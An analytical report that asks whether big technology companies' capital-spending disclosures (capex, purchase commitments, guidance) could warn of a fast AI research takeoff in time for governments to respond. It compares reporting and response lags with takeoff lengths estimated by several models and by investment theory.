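# Capital-spending data as a warning of AI takeoff: investment lead times and reporting delays compared with how long a takeoff might last

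## The durations being compared

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In one sense of the term, takeoff begins when AI systems can do AI research about as well as people can, and ends when they do it far better. In a second sense, it is a period in which AI sharply accelerates economic growth. The first could happen well before the second. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. In this report, "takeoff" on its own has the first sense.

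The length of a takeoff determines how much time people have to change course. Chan and colleagues worry about a takeoff that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. Some defences could keep pace, for example in computer security, where attack and defence both run on software. Others, such as vaccines, could not. AI might speed up the design of a virus and its vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. Legal and institutional safeguards can also take years to set up. But Chan and colleagues also say that AI could become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it does so in general, which would give society more warning, and that AI could help governments respond faster.

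Any early sign of a takeoff would therefore be valuable, but the most direct signs are hard for outsiders to see. AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues judge the companies' voluntary reporting on how far those systems have automated research to be incomplete and uneven. Spending is more visible because companies listed on a stock exchange have to publish it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). But data centers, chip plants and power supplies take from one to several years to plan and build, and companies publish their spending only once a quarter, while in some models a takeoff lasts only months. Which takeoff speeds could spending data reveal early enough for someone to act?

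### Takeoffs with and without new hardware

How long a takeoff might last depends partly on what drives it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI, each with its own built-in delay.

In the software loop, AI systems write better training algorithms, produce better training data and find better ways of using a finished model, and the improved AI then does more of this work. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though some improvements to an already trained model take much less time. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the design work of semiconductor companies. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but the design matters little until many such chips exist. Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already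 exist would take around 12 months, based on the yearly doubling of Nvidia's AI chip revenue. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, each of which takes years.

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can learn from their own workflows, whereas much chip know-how passes from master to apprentice inside other firms. A software-driven intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which the software loop alone accelerates progress, without new hardware. Of the three kinds they describe, it has the greatest potential to be sudden. They add that all the delays might shrink once AI also starts to speed up physical work.

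Whether the software loop can sustain itself depends on the returns to research effort (*r*), the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of research input. Suppose AI research is fully automated, meaning AI can do all the research work of an AI company. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement adds enough research labour to make the next round faster. If *r* is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the labour grows, and progress slows. Estimates of *r* are uncertain, and Davidson and colleagues allow that the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take anywhere from months to decades.

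A takeoff that runs through the two hardware loops would involve orders and payments for the machines, buildings and power that chip factories need. A software-driven takeoff could run on chips that are already installed, and their owners would have recorded the purchase long before the takeoff began. Chan and colleagues calculate that a single leading AI developer today has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current systems do.

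The weak point in this argument is the need for experiments. Researchers test new algorithms by running them, and if useful tests have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion and that further progress would need more chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Some small-scale tests do predict large-scale results, but nobody knows how far that will hold. Even if a takeoff could happen without new chips, companies might still buy them, since a company whose AI had just become far more useful would have good reason to want more of it.

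### How an investment reaches the accounts

A large technology company typically starts planning with a forecast of how much computing its customers and researchers will need. Managers turn the forecast into a budget, and senior executives and the board approve the biggest items. Planning for a given year begins the year before. The trade site PPC Land reported that in autumn 2025, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that the company had begun planning for 2026 and that its computing needs had already outgrown its expectations from one quarter earlier.

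The lead time of an investment is the time from the decision to invest until the asset works. After a company approves a data center, it signs contracts for land, electricity, construction and servers. Suppliers then build and deliver the parts, and the company assembles them before the data center starts work. In Amazon's published summary of his 2026 letter to shareholders, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that the company's cloud division typically pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can start billing customers for them. He expected much of the division's 2026 spending to earn money only in 2027 and 2028.

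Companies publish different figures at different stages of this process. The oldest and best known is capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Capex guidance is the company's public forecast of its capex, usually for the current or next year. A purchase commitment is a binding contract to buy equipment, capacity or power later, which the company discloses before it spends the money. According to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), a blogger's reading of the companies' quarterly filings, a signed contract stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, and depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its life, begins only when the asset is ready for use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes a figure for almost every stage, and the table combines Sean's numbers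 with the guidance that Fitzgerald lists.

| Figure | What it measures | Alphabet, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | Contracts signed, goods not yet delivered | $924.4 billion at 30 September |
| Capex guidance | Spending the company expects | $195–205 billion for 2026 |
| Capex | Money spent on long-lived assets | $51.4 billion in the third quarter |
| Assets not yet in service | Money spent, equipment not yet working | $145.3 billion at 30 September |
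| Depreciation | Cost of working assets, spread over their lives | $22.0 billion in nine months |

A change of plan appears later in rows further down the table. Alphabet's capex in the first nine months of 2026 was about twice what it was in the same months of 2025, while its depreciation grew by less than 50%.

The figures near the top move earlier, but each is unreliable for a different reason. Companies revise guidance during the year. Meta expected to spend $115–135 billion in January 2026 and $130–145 billion in July, and by October the lower end had reached $135 billion in Fitzgerald's table. Companies often describe the following year's spending without giving a figure. Alphabet's finance chief said in October that capex would rise significantly in 2027 but gave no range, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*.

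Capex follows deliveries, which can be late even when investment plans haven't changed. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 after forecasting $50 billion. The company said some outside suppliers had delivered cloud capacity late, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. The shortfall therefore did not show that Microsoft wanted to invest less.

Purchase commitments can jump long before capex does. Alphabet's stood at $811 billion at the end of June 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*), nearly $500 billion more than three months earlier, according to the Chinese financial-news report *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！* (金融界, 2026). But Alphabet's guidance for 2026 capex was only $20 billion higher in July than in January. Payment timing explains the gap. Of the $924.4 billion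 in commitments at the end of September, Alphabet has to pay only $213.4 billion within 12 months.

Commitments also vary in what they cover and how long they last. Alphabet's include content licences, and some of its energy contracts run to 2054. An analyst cannot simply add up different companies' totals, because the companies count commitments differently. Where a price or volume can vary, Alphabet counts the contractual maximum in its multi-year commitments, while Meta and Amazon count the minimum. Amazon leaves out ordinary orders that it could cancel, and Microsoft publishes no total. Companies also report some large obligations elsewhere in their filings. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, lists $130.5 billion of Alphabet leases that have not yet started and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Sean puts Meta's unstarted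 leases at $355.7 billion, compared with $454.5 billion of purchase commitments.

### What "in time to matter" means

A warning is useful only if someone can still act on it. Three delays stand between a change in spending and a finished response. The reporting lag is the time from an event, such as the signing of a contract, until a published figure includes it. The detection lag is the further time until enough figures exist to tell a change of trend from noise. Microsoft's late deliveries show why one quarter may not be enough. The response time is what a company or government needs to act once it accepts the signal. Write these as *R*, *D* and *A*, and let *W* be the time from the event until the outcome can no longer be changed. The warning comes in time to matter if

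*R* + *D* + *A* < *W*.

An example with invented dates shows how the delays add up. A cloud company's AI research suddenly accelerates, and the company places far larger orders for servers.

| Invented date | Event | Days since the orders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2031 | The company signs the orders | 0 |
| 30 April 2031 | It publishes its first-quarter figures, which include them | 110 |
| 30 July 2031 | Second-quarter figures confirm that the rise was no one-off | 201 |
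| 30 January 2032 | The government finishes putting emergency rules in place | 385 |

The reporting lag is 110 days, the detection lag 91 days and the response time 184 days. If the outcome can still be changed until 1 June 2032, the rules arrive four months early. If it can be changed only until 1 November 2031, they arrive three months late, and the first figures are useless even though by that date they have been public for half a year and officials accepted the signal in July.

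Governments could shorten some of these delays. Acting on the April figures alone would save 91 days but cause more false alarms. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance, such as procedures for pausing particular AI research workloads in data centers, and activate them as evidence comes in. If such preparation cut the response time in the example to 60 days, the rules would be in place on 28 September 2031, about a month before the earlier deadline.

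*W* is the hardest of the four to determine. It depends on the outcome in question, since the last date for stockpiling vaccines is unlikely to be the last date for keeping control of an AI system. Chan and colleagues warn that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins, and they concede that even the onset of the explosion is hard to define precisely. Any estimate of *W* depends on a model of takeoff, and an observer may not know the true value until the time has run out.

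### Anticipation and reaction

The durations so far are measured from when the spending happens. Comparing spending data with takeoff speeds also requires knowing when the spending happens relative to the takeoff. Spending could signal a takeoff in two ways. It can rise beforehand, because investors expect a takeoff and want to own the chips when it comes (anticipation), or it can rise in response, because AI has already become more capable and its owners want to run more of it (reaction).

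Let *T* be the time from the start of the takeoff until the outcome can no longer be changed, and *S* the time from the start of the takeoff until spending jumps, with *S* negative if the jump comes first. Then *W* = *T* − *S*. Suppose the delays total a little under 13 months, as in the invented example, and *T* is ten months. If companies react two months after the takeoff starts, *W* is eight months and the warning comes too late. If they placed their orders six months before it started, *W* is 16 months and the warning comes in time. With these delays, a jump in spending that is a reaction to such a takeoff can't give adequate warning, however large it is, because *W* is at most ten months.

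Capital spending in anticipation of a takeoff gives earlier warning than spending in reaction to one, but it is weaker evidence because it reflects what investors believe. They may spend heavily before a takeoff that never comes, or fail to foresee one that does. Spending in reaction to a takeoff responds to something that has happened, but it comes later, and a software-driven takeoff might not require much new hardware.

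Published figures do not separate the two kinds. Li's remark about Meta's computing needs describes a reaction to growing demand for computing, not to a takeoff. Jassy's account of Amazon mixes the two. He wrote that the company was not investing approximately $200 billion in 2026 "on a hunch" and pointed to customer commitments, including one of over $100 billion from OpenAI. That contract is existing demand for Amazon, but it is also OpenAI's bet on how much computing it will need in later years. A bet of that size could reflect an expected takeoff or simply an expectation that the present growth in AI use will continue.

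## How long models say a takeoff would last

Whether a jump in spending comes early enough depends on *T*, the time from the start of a takeoff until nobody can change the outcome. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so any figure for *T* comes from a model. Most models instead estimate how quickly AI would improve once it can do all of an AI company's research work. People could lose the chance to change course well before that improvement ends, so a modelled takeoff of six months probably gives them less than six months to act.

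The estimates run from a few weeks to more than a decade, and a handful of uncertain inputs account for most of that spread.

### Software alone, with no new chips

Forethought, which also published the analysis of the three loops by Davidson and colleagues, simulated the software loop on its own in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts on the day an AI company puts fully automated research to work. Forethought assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as able as that researcher and thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It also assumes that the company's stock of computing power stays constant. Forethought calls this assumption conservative, since companies would probably keep adding chips, which would speed progress further.

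Forethought estimates that AI software, here meaning everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, has recently doubled about every three months. It counts software as having doubled when the improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Forethought starts from an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. It shortens this to six months to include improvements that companies make after training, and then to three because it considers a more capable AI more valuable than an extra copy.

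One of the three inputs that drive the results is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves after full automation than it did in 2020–2024. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated how much full automation would accelerate AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5, which Forethought converts to 10 times for software. Their separate estimates for each source of improvement convert to 28 times, and a simple economic formula gives 15. Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker AI will already have made the easiest improvements.

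Forethought bases its estimate of the returns to research effort, *r*, on Epoch's study of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. Forethought raises this figure to 2.8 because efficient training also yields more capable models, and to 4 to include improvements after training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because researchers would no longer get more chips for experiments each year, to 1.7 because they could no longer pick up ideas that work only on larger machines, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software matures. The final value is close to the original 1.4 only because several large corrections happen to cancel. Forethought's range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6.

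The remaining input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, and that human learning is far from optimal. Together, these two gaps leave room for efficiency to grow by 6 to 16 powers of ten. The effective computing power behind AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. Forethought acknowledges that this input involves a good deal of guesswork.

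The simulation also needs *p*, the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Its median is 0.3, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. The length of each doubling then follows from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is negative and the next doubling is shorter. Forethought's model lowers *r* by the same small amount after every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero when software hits its limit.

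At the median values, a three-month doubling time and an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes 91 ÷ 8, or about 11 days. The exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, so the second doubling takes 97% as long as the first, and the fourth still takes more than ten days. By day 43, software has doubled four times, which is a year of software progress at the old pace. Doublings keep getting shorter until about the sixteenth, which takes 8.6 days, and then get longer as *r* drops below 1. Forethought credits software with half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress correspond to 24 software doublings, which take a little over seven months.

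So in the median case, there is one large jump in speed on the first day, followed by a mild acceleration. The table applies the same formula, changing one input at a time and keeping the others at their medians.

| Initial speed-up | *r* at the start | Time for three years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 7 months |
| 32 | 1.2 | 8 weeks |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2½ years |
| 8 | 2.4 | 3 months |
| 8 | 0.6 | 12 years |

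Much of the debate about takeoff concerns whether *r* is above or below 1. A value slightly above or below 1 makes little difference to how long the first few years' worth of progress takes. With *r* fixed at exactly 1, the median case takes nine months. A value far below 1 makes a large difference, and so does the size of the initial jump. The evidence for the size of that jump is five researchers' guesses and some rough calculations.

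Forethought ran its model many times with randomly drawn inputs. It estimates about a 60% chance that three or more years of AI progress will fit into one year, and about a 40% chance that they will fit into four months. Three years is the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. For ten or more years of progress, the chance is about 20% for one year and 10% for four months. Forethought does not expect progress to run 30 times faster than now over a whole year unless AI research changes fundamentally, and it warns readers not to trust its figures beyond one significant figure.

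### Seventeen months without a jump

Chan and colleagues also start from full automation, but in their calculation research begins at today's pace and speeds up only through the loop itself. They use estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the fields, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take

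4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Nine doublings multiply efficiency by 512, which is a little under three years of AI progress on Forethought's conversion. The two calculations therefore cover a similar amount of progress, one in seven months and the other in 17. An eightfold jump at the start would cut the 17 months to about two.

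Forecasters who agree on *r* could still disagree by years about how long a takeoff would last, because the result also depends on how much faster research goes with more researchers. The averages that Chan and colleagues use imply that doubling research labour multiplies the pace by about 2.6. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth economists normally assume the pace would at most double. Forethought's median implies that it rises by only about 23%. If *r* stays the same but Forethought's median replaces the historical average, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about six years.

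Chan and colleagues leave shortages of chips and data out of this calculation for simplicity. In two of the three fields, the uncertainty range for *r* includes values below 1.

### Where the clock starts

AI already does part of the work of AI research, so acceleration could begin before full automation. Forethought tests this in a variant it calls the gradual boost. AI first speeds up software progress by 10%, and the boost then grows over five years to the full speed-up of 2 to 32 times. Computing power grows about 4,000-fold over the same five years, which would require investment, and then stops growing.

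Research problems are easier at an earlier starting point, so when Forethought starts the simulation earlier, it raises the median *r* to 1.7 and the median distance to the limits from 11 years of progress to 14. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, while the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. Forethought is skeptical of the more generous inputs. Still, an observer might find this takeoff easier to anticipate, because several years of growing acceleration precede the fast stretch, which is no slower than in the simulation that starts later.

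The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has a much shorter takeoff, in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer, then a superhuman AI researcher, then superintelligent, all within months in 2027. Forethought's simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median. The scenario's own forecasters have since moved to later dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave a substantial chance that superhuman programmers would arrive by 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced that forecast in December, puts full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation.

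*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of what happens when AI companies deliberately slow down, uses a takeoff of 18 months, a figure it credits to the AI Futures Project. That is the time from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes a company working at full speed, with half its computing power on research into more capable AI and 5% on safety. People would still be choosing what to work on for some of the 18 months, so the same takeoff would look shorter if measured from the point when AI can do all the research.

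Outsiders may also be unable to tell that a takeoff has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts a measure from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other. The AI version compares the strength of the feedback from self-improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. The measure can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while it is still below 1.

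### Do automated researchers need more chips?

Every short takeoff above depends on a vastly larger workforce making good use of the same chips. In Forethought's scenario, each unit of research labour would have 1/900 of the computing power it had before. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1, at which extra labour always helps, but by diminishing amounts. If labour and chips have equal weight, 900 times the labour then multiplies total research input by 30, the square root of 900. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, it multiplies the input by just under 2, and no amount of extra labour could raise that above 2.

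According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the available estimates range from fixed proportions, in which extra researchers are useless without extra chips, to easy substitution between the two.

Better algorithms would not remove the bottleneck by themselves. Chan and colleagues explain that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion, so an experiment that has to keep up with those runs takes the same share of the chips as before. Chan and colleagues also distrust the historical estimates of *r*, because the researchers in the data got more chips every year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Estimates that leave this out attribute to researchers progress that the chips made possible,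 so *r* with a fixed stock of chips would be lower than estimated.

Forethought accepts part of the objection and makes two of its downward corrections to *r* for this reason. But it argues that the most important experiments are about as large as the leading training runs, which have grown along with computing power, so companies have not been able to run more of them. AI researchers interviewed by the *AI 2027* team thought a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by only 40%. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may turn to methods that need less computing power.

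These replies make a hard bottleneck less likely but don't rule it out. The interviewees were giving opinions about a tenfold cut, whereas Forethought's scenario involves a 900-fold cut. Nobody seems to have tested a cut that large by giving a strong research team a tiny fraction of its usual chips and measuring how much it slows down.

Some sceptics expect the explosion to start and then run out. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, as Forethought summarises them, doubt that it would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which Forethought equates to about a year of AI progress. At the median pace, that would take under three months, after which improvement would again depend on adding chips. Such a burst would be very hard to catch in quarterly figures, but it would leave AI less far ahead of people than a longer takeoff would.

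### Is the loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly AI progress currently feeds back on itself. Better AI can raise research output, which can in turn improve AI, but this loop accelerates progress only if the strengths of its links, multiplied together, are large enough. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the feedback is currently too weak to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. The paper also allows that AI might improve mainly on benchmarks of AI research without getting much better at work that the wider economy values.

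Chan and colleagues accept the calculation and expect newer systems to close the gap. They cite an Anthropic report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. This is strong evidence that Anthropic is delegating work to AI but weaker evidence that its research is speeding up, because the company rates its own work and the delegated tasks may not have been holding research back. Chan and colleagues also mention debugging problems that experienced researchers at OpenAI can solve but GPT-6 cannot.

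Tadepalli drops the assumption of full automation and asks what would have to improve along the way. AI would need to improve in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and no extra work gets done.

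Tadepalli estimates returns of about 3.5 for capability, well above the 1 needed for an explosion, but only just over 1 for efficiency. AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the leading companies' research staff grew about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of the two growth rates gives an *r* of 1.07. An explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 random draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The share was zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the need for chips in experiments and training, so it does not answer the objection about computing power.

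With an *r* of 1.07 and the median *p*, Forethought's formula implies that software would have to double about 50 times before its pace of improvement doubled. The length of such a takeoff would therefore depend almost entirely on how much full automation sped up progress at the start.

### How fast the loop can turn

Ord objects that the mathematics of many of these models treats AI as improving continuously, whereas in practice someone has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Doubling time depends on both the generation time and the size of the gain per generation, so in a formula it can shrink towards zero even if every generation still takes three months. Progress can run away to infinity, as it does in the simplest versions of these models, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly to zero.

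Ord thinks that very unlikely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, takes months. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. He suggests that growth in a takeoff would accelerate while machines replace people in the loop, then stay steady and very fast at the minimum generation time, and then plateau.

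Ord gives no dates, but his argument applies most strongly to the shortest takeoffs. If a training run takes about three months, two fit in a seven-month takeoff and none in an eight-week one. Forethought addresses this problem with a variant of its model in which training gets shorter whenever research speeds up, and the results barely change. But the variant sets no minimum training time, an assumption Ord doubts. Short takeoffs remain possible if companies can make most of the gains by improving a model they have already trained, or can train new ones in days.

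### Slower routes through factories and the economy

Hardware might sustain a takeoff even if software alone cannot. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would accelerate after automation at about 50% for software alone, 75% if AI also takes over chip design, and 90% if AI and robots also build the chip factories. Each past doubling of research into computer hardware has produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. If robots could build every kind of machine they need and had enough raw materials, doubling their number would double production. These estimates leave out regulation and conflict, which could slow progress in any of the three cases.

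The most likely route to acceleration is therefore also the slowest, because it requires building new chip factories. A takeoff by this route is very unlikely to finish within months unless AI also learns to build factories much faster.

In the economic sense, a takeoff is a sharp acceleration of growth. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the definition also requires an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. Even a slow takeoff would involve fast growth, since doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, while at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double. An economy whose output doubled in eight years, then four, then two, then one would take 15 years in total.

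The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speeds differently. According to AI Impacts' account of his book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. By these definitions, nearly all the models above describe moderate takeoffs, including those that many people would call alarmingly fast.

Output can also be a late indicator. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually for years while the part of the economy that runs on it stayed small. Total output would hardly move until that part was large, and then it would surge. A long economic takeoff is therefore not simply a slower version of a short takeoff in AI research.

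### Five lengths to compare

The models support a range of lengths much better than any single figure. Forethought and Chan et al. both infer *r* from past growth in the number of researchers and the efficiency of AI, so their estimates, which roughly agree on months or about a year, are not independent. The table gives five lengths that cover most of the range and what would have to be true for each.

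| Length | Estimates at or near it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Eight weeks from Forethought's formula with the highest initial speed-up | Research hardly limited by chips, and gains that need no long training runs |
| 4 to 6 months | Forethought's 40% chance of three years' progress within four months (its median inputs give about seven); the schedule of *AI 2027* | A jump of about eightfold or more at full automation, and *r* above 1 |
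| 12 to 18 months | 17 months to a tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues; 18 months in *Agreements Have a Clock* | A strong loop without a large jump, or a clock that starts before full automation |
| 3 or more years | Three years from Forethought's formula with a twofold speed-up and *r* fixed at 1 | Experiments that need many chips, or a takeoff that waits for better chips |
| A decade | Christiano's slow takeoff, measured in world output; a takeoff through the chip-production loop of Davidson and colleagues | Weak returns from software, so that growth depends on factories, power and robots |

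## Whether spending would rise before, during or after a takeoff

Economists have studied the timing of investment for decades, mostly with factories in mind. In their theories, companies can have reasons to spend well before a boom they expect, and also reasons to wait until it arrives. Spending could therefore jump before a takeoff or in response to one.

### Decisions from earlier quarters

In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott presented a model of the business cycle in which an investment project takes four quarters to finish and a company pays 25% of the cost in each. The company's spending in any quarter is therefore 25% of the total cost of the projects it started in that quarter and the previous three.

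Suppose a company starts $4 billion of data centers every quarter and spreads the cost of each batch evenly over four quarters, so it spends $4 billion a quarter. Its managers then decide that AI is about to become far more valuable, and they start $12 billion a quarter instead. Spending rises to $6 billion in the first quarter, then to $8 billion, $10 billion and $12 billion. After one quarter an outsider sees a 50% rise, although the company has tripled the value of the data centers it starts. A loss of confidence shows up just as slowly. If the managers go back to starting $4 billion a quarter after a year, the company still spends $10 billion in the next quarter.

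Capex in this model reflects an average of managers' beliefs over the past year, weighted by the payment terms. If the company paid suppliers only on completion, its spending would stay at $4 billion for three quarters and jump to $12 billion in the fourth. New purchase commitments would triple in the first quarter whatever the payment terms.

### The cost of hurrying

Companies that expect to need more chips have a reason to start buying early, because buying them all at once is expensive. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost. *GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI that links AI progress to automation and economic growth, includes such a cost because chip plants take years to build and the specialised equipment inside them is hard to produce in larger numbers. If *x* is the amount of computing power the world adds in a year, as a share of what it already has, then each unit costs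 this many times its normal price:

((1 + *ax*)^*χ* − 1) ÷ (*χax*)

The constant *a* sets how soon the extra cost starts to matter, and *χ* sets how steeply it rises. *GATE* considers values of *χ* above 2. If *a* = 1 and *χ* = 3, for example, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs about 10% more than normal per unit, doubling it costs 2.3 times the normal price, and tripling it costs 4.3 times. Doubling it over two years costs only about 1.5 times the normal price, so buyers who anticipate the need save more than a third by starting a year earlier, before counting the extra wear on chips they own for longer.

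*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) shows that what capex reveals about companies' beliefs depends heavily on adjustment costs, the extra expense of adding capital quickly. Its model contains an AI sector whose productivity can suddenly jump. Without adjustment costs, companies in that sector consider only the chance of a jump in the next period, because they can always buy more capital later. A company certain of a takeoff in 2030 would have no reason to buy chips for it in 2027. With adjustment costs, what companies buy now depends on the whole expected path of productivity.

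The simpler version, without adjustment costs, has a formula for the amount of capital a company wants:

desired capital ∝ *z* × (1 − *p* + *p* × *b*^(1−*α*))^(1/(1−*α*))

Here *z* is current productivity, *p* is the chance of a jump in the next period, *b* is the size of the jump, and *α* is the share of income that goes to capital. Wachter and Wachter infer from actual and forecast capex that AI productivity has recently jumped about 2.7-fold. With *b* = 2.7 and a capital share of one third, a 50% chance of another such jump makes a company want 78% more capital than if it expected none. A 78% productivity gain that had already happened, with no further jump expected, would have the same effect, so the same spending could be a response to either an expected gain or a past one.

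### The case for waiting

A company that builds a data center can't get most of its money back if demand turns out to be weak. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that such a company should often wait for more information even when the investment looks profitable on average, because it can then decide not to build if the news is bad.

Suppose a company can build a data center for $10 billion, either now or in a year. The data center will be worth $18 billion if AI keeps improving fast and $6 billion if not, and everyone will know which within a year. At even odds, building now earns $2 billion on average. Waiting earns $8 billion in the good case and nothing in the bad one, which averages $4 billion, or $3.6 billion after discounting for the year's delay at 10%. So the company waits. If it had to decide now or never, it would build whenever it thought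 the good case more than 33% likely, but because it can wait, it builds now only if that probability is above 85%.

This makes it harder to infer managers' beliefs from their spending. Managers could go from thinking fast progress is 40% likely to thinking it is 80% likely without ordering anything, and then order a great deal when they became slightly more confident. Their spending would be strong evidence of what they believed, but it would come late.

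Competition makes waiting less attractive. If a rival's head start cut the value of a late data center in the good case from $18 billion to $13 billion, the company would build now whenever the chance of the good case was above 43%. Long construction times have a similar effect, because a company that waits a year for proof and then takes two years to build goes three years without the data center. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* nevertheless concludes that uncertain returns keep investors from putting everything they have into computing power.

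Competition can also make companies order earlier, but it makes those orders weaker evidence of what the buyers expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) points out that a company may spend heavily because falling behind a successful rival would be catastrophic, rather than because it has concluded that such a success is close.

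### Two models in which spending comes first

Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the analysis of the three loops, published an influential takeoff model in 2023. His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains the model's basic assumption that AI becomes steadily more capable as companies train it with more computing power and better algorithms. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could do all of them, and gives its median length as 3.6 years.

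In Davidson's model, spending on AI grows at a moderate rate until investors "wake up" to what AI could be worth. He assumes this happens when AI has automated about 6% of cognitive work. Investment then grows faster and pays for larger training runs, which produce AI that can automate more work, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Takeoff begins at 20% automation, so spending should normally accelerate before then.

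But Davidson chose the 6% himself. The model doesn't calculate the profits that companies would expect from investing, which he calls a significant weakness. It also includes only one warning, the wake-up. Spending then keeps growing at the faster rate, with no further change to mark the start of takeoff. The wake-up may already have happened. By Wachter and Wachter's count, the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. If investors have woken up in Davidson's sense, they probably did so around 2024.

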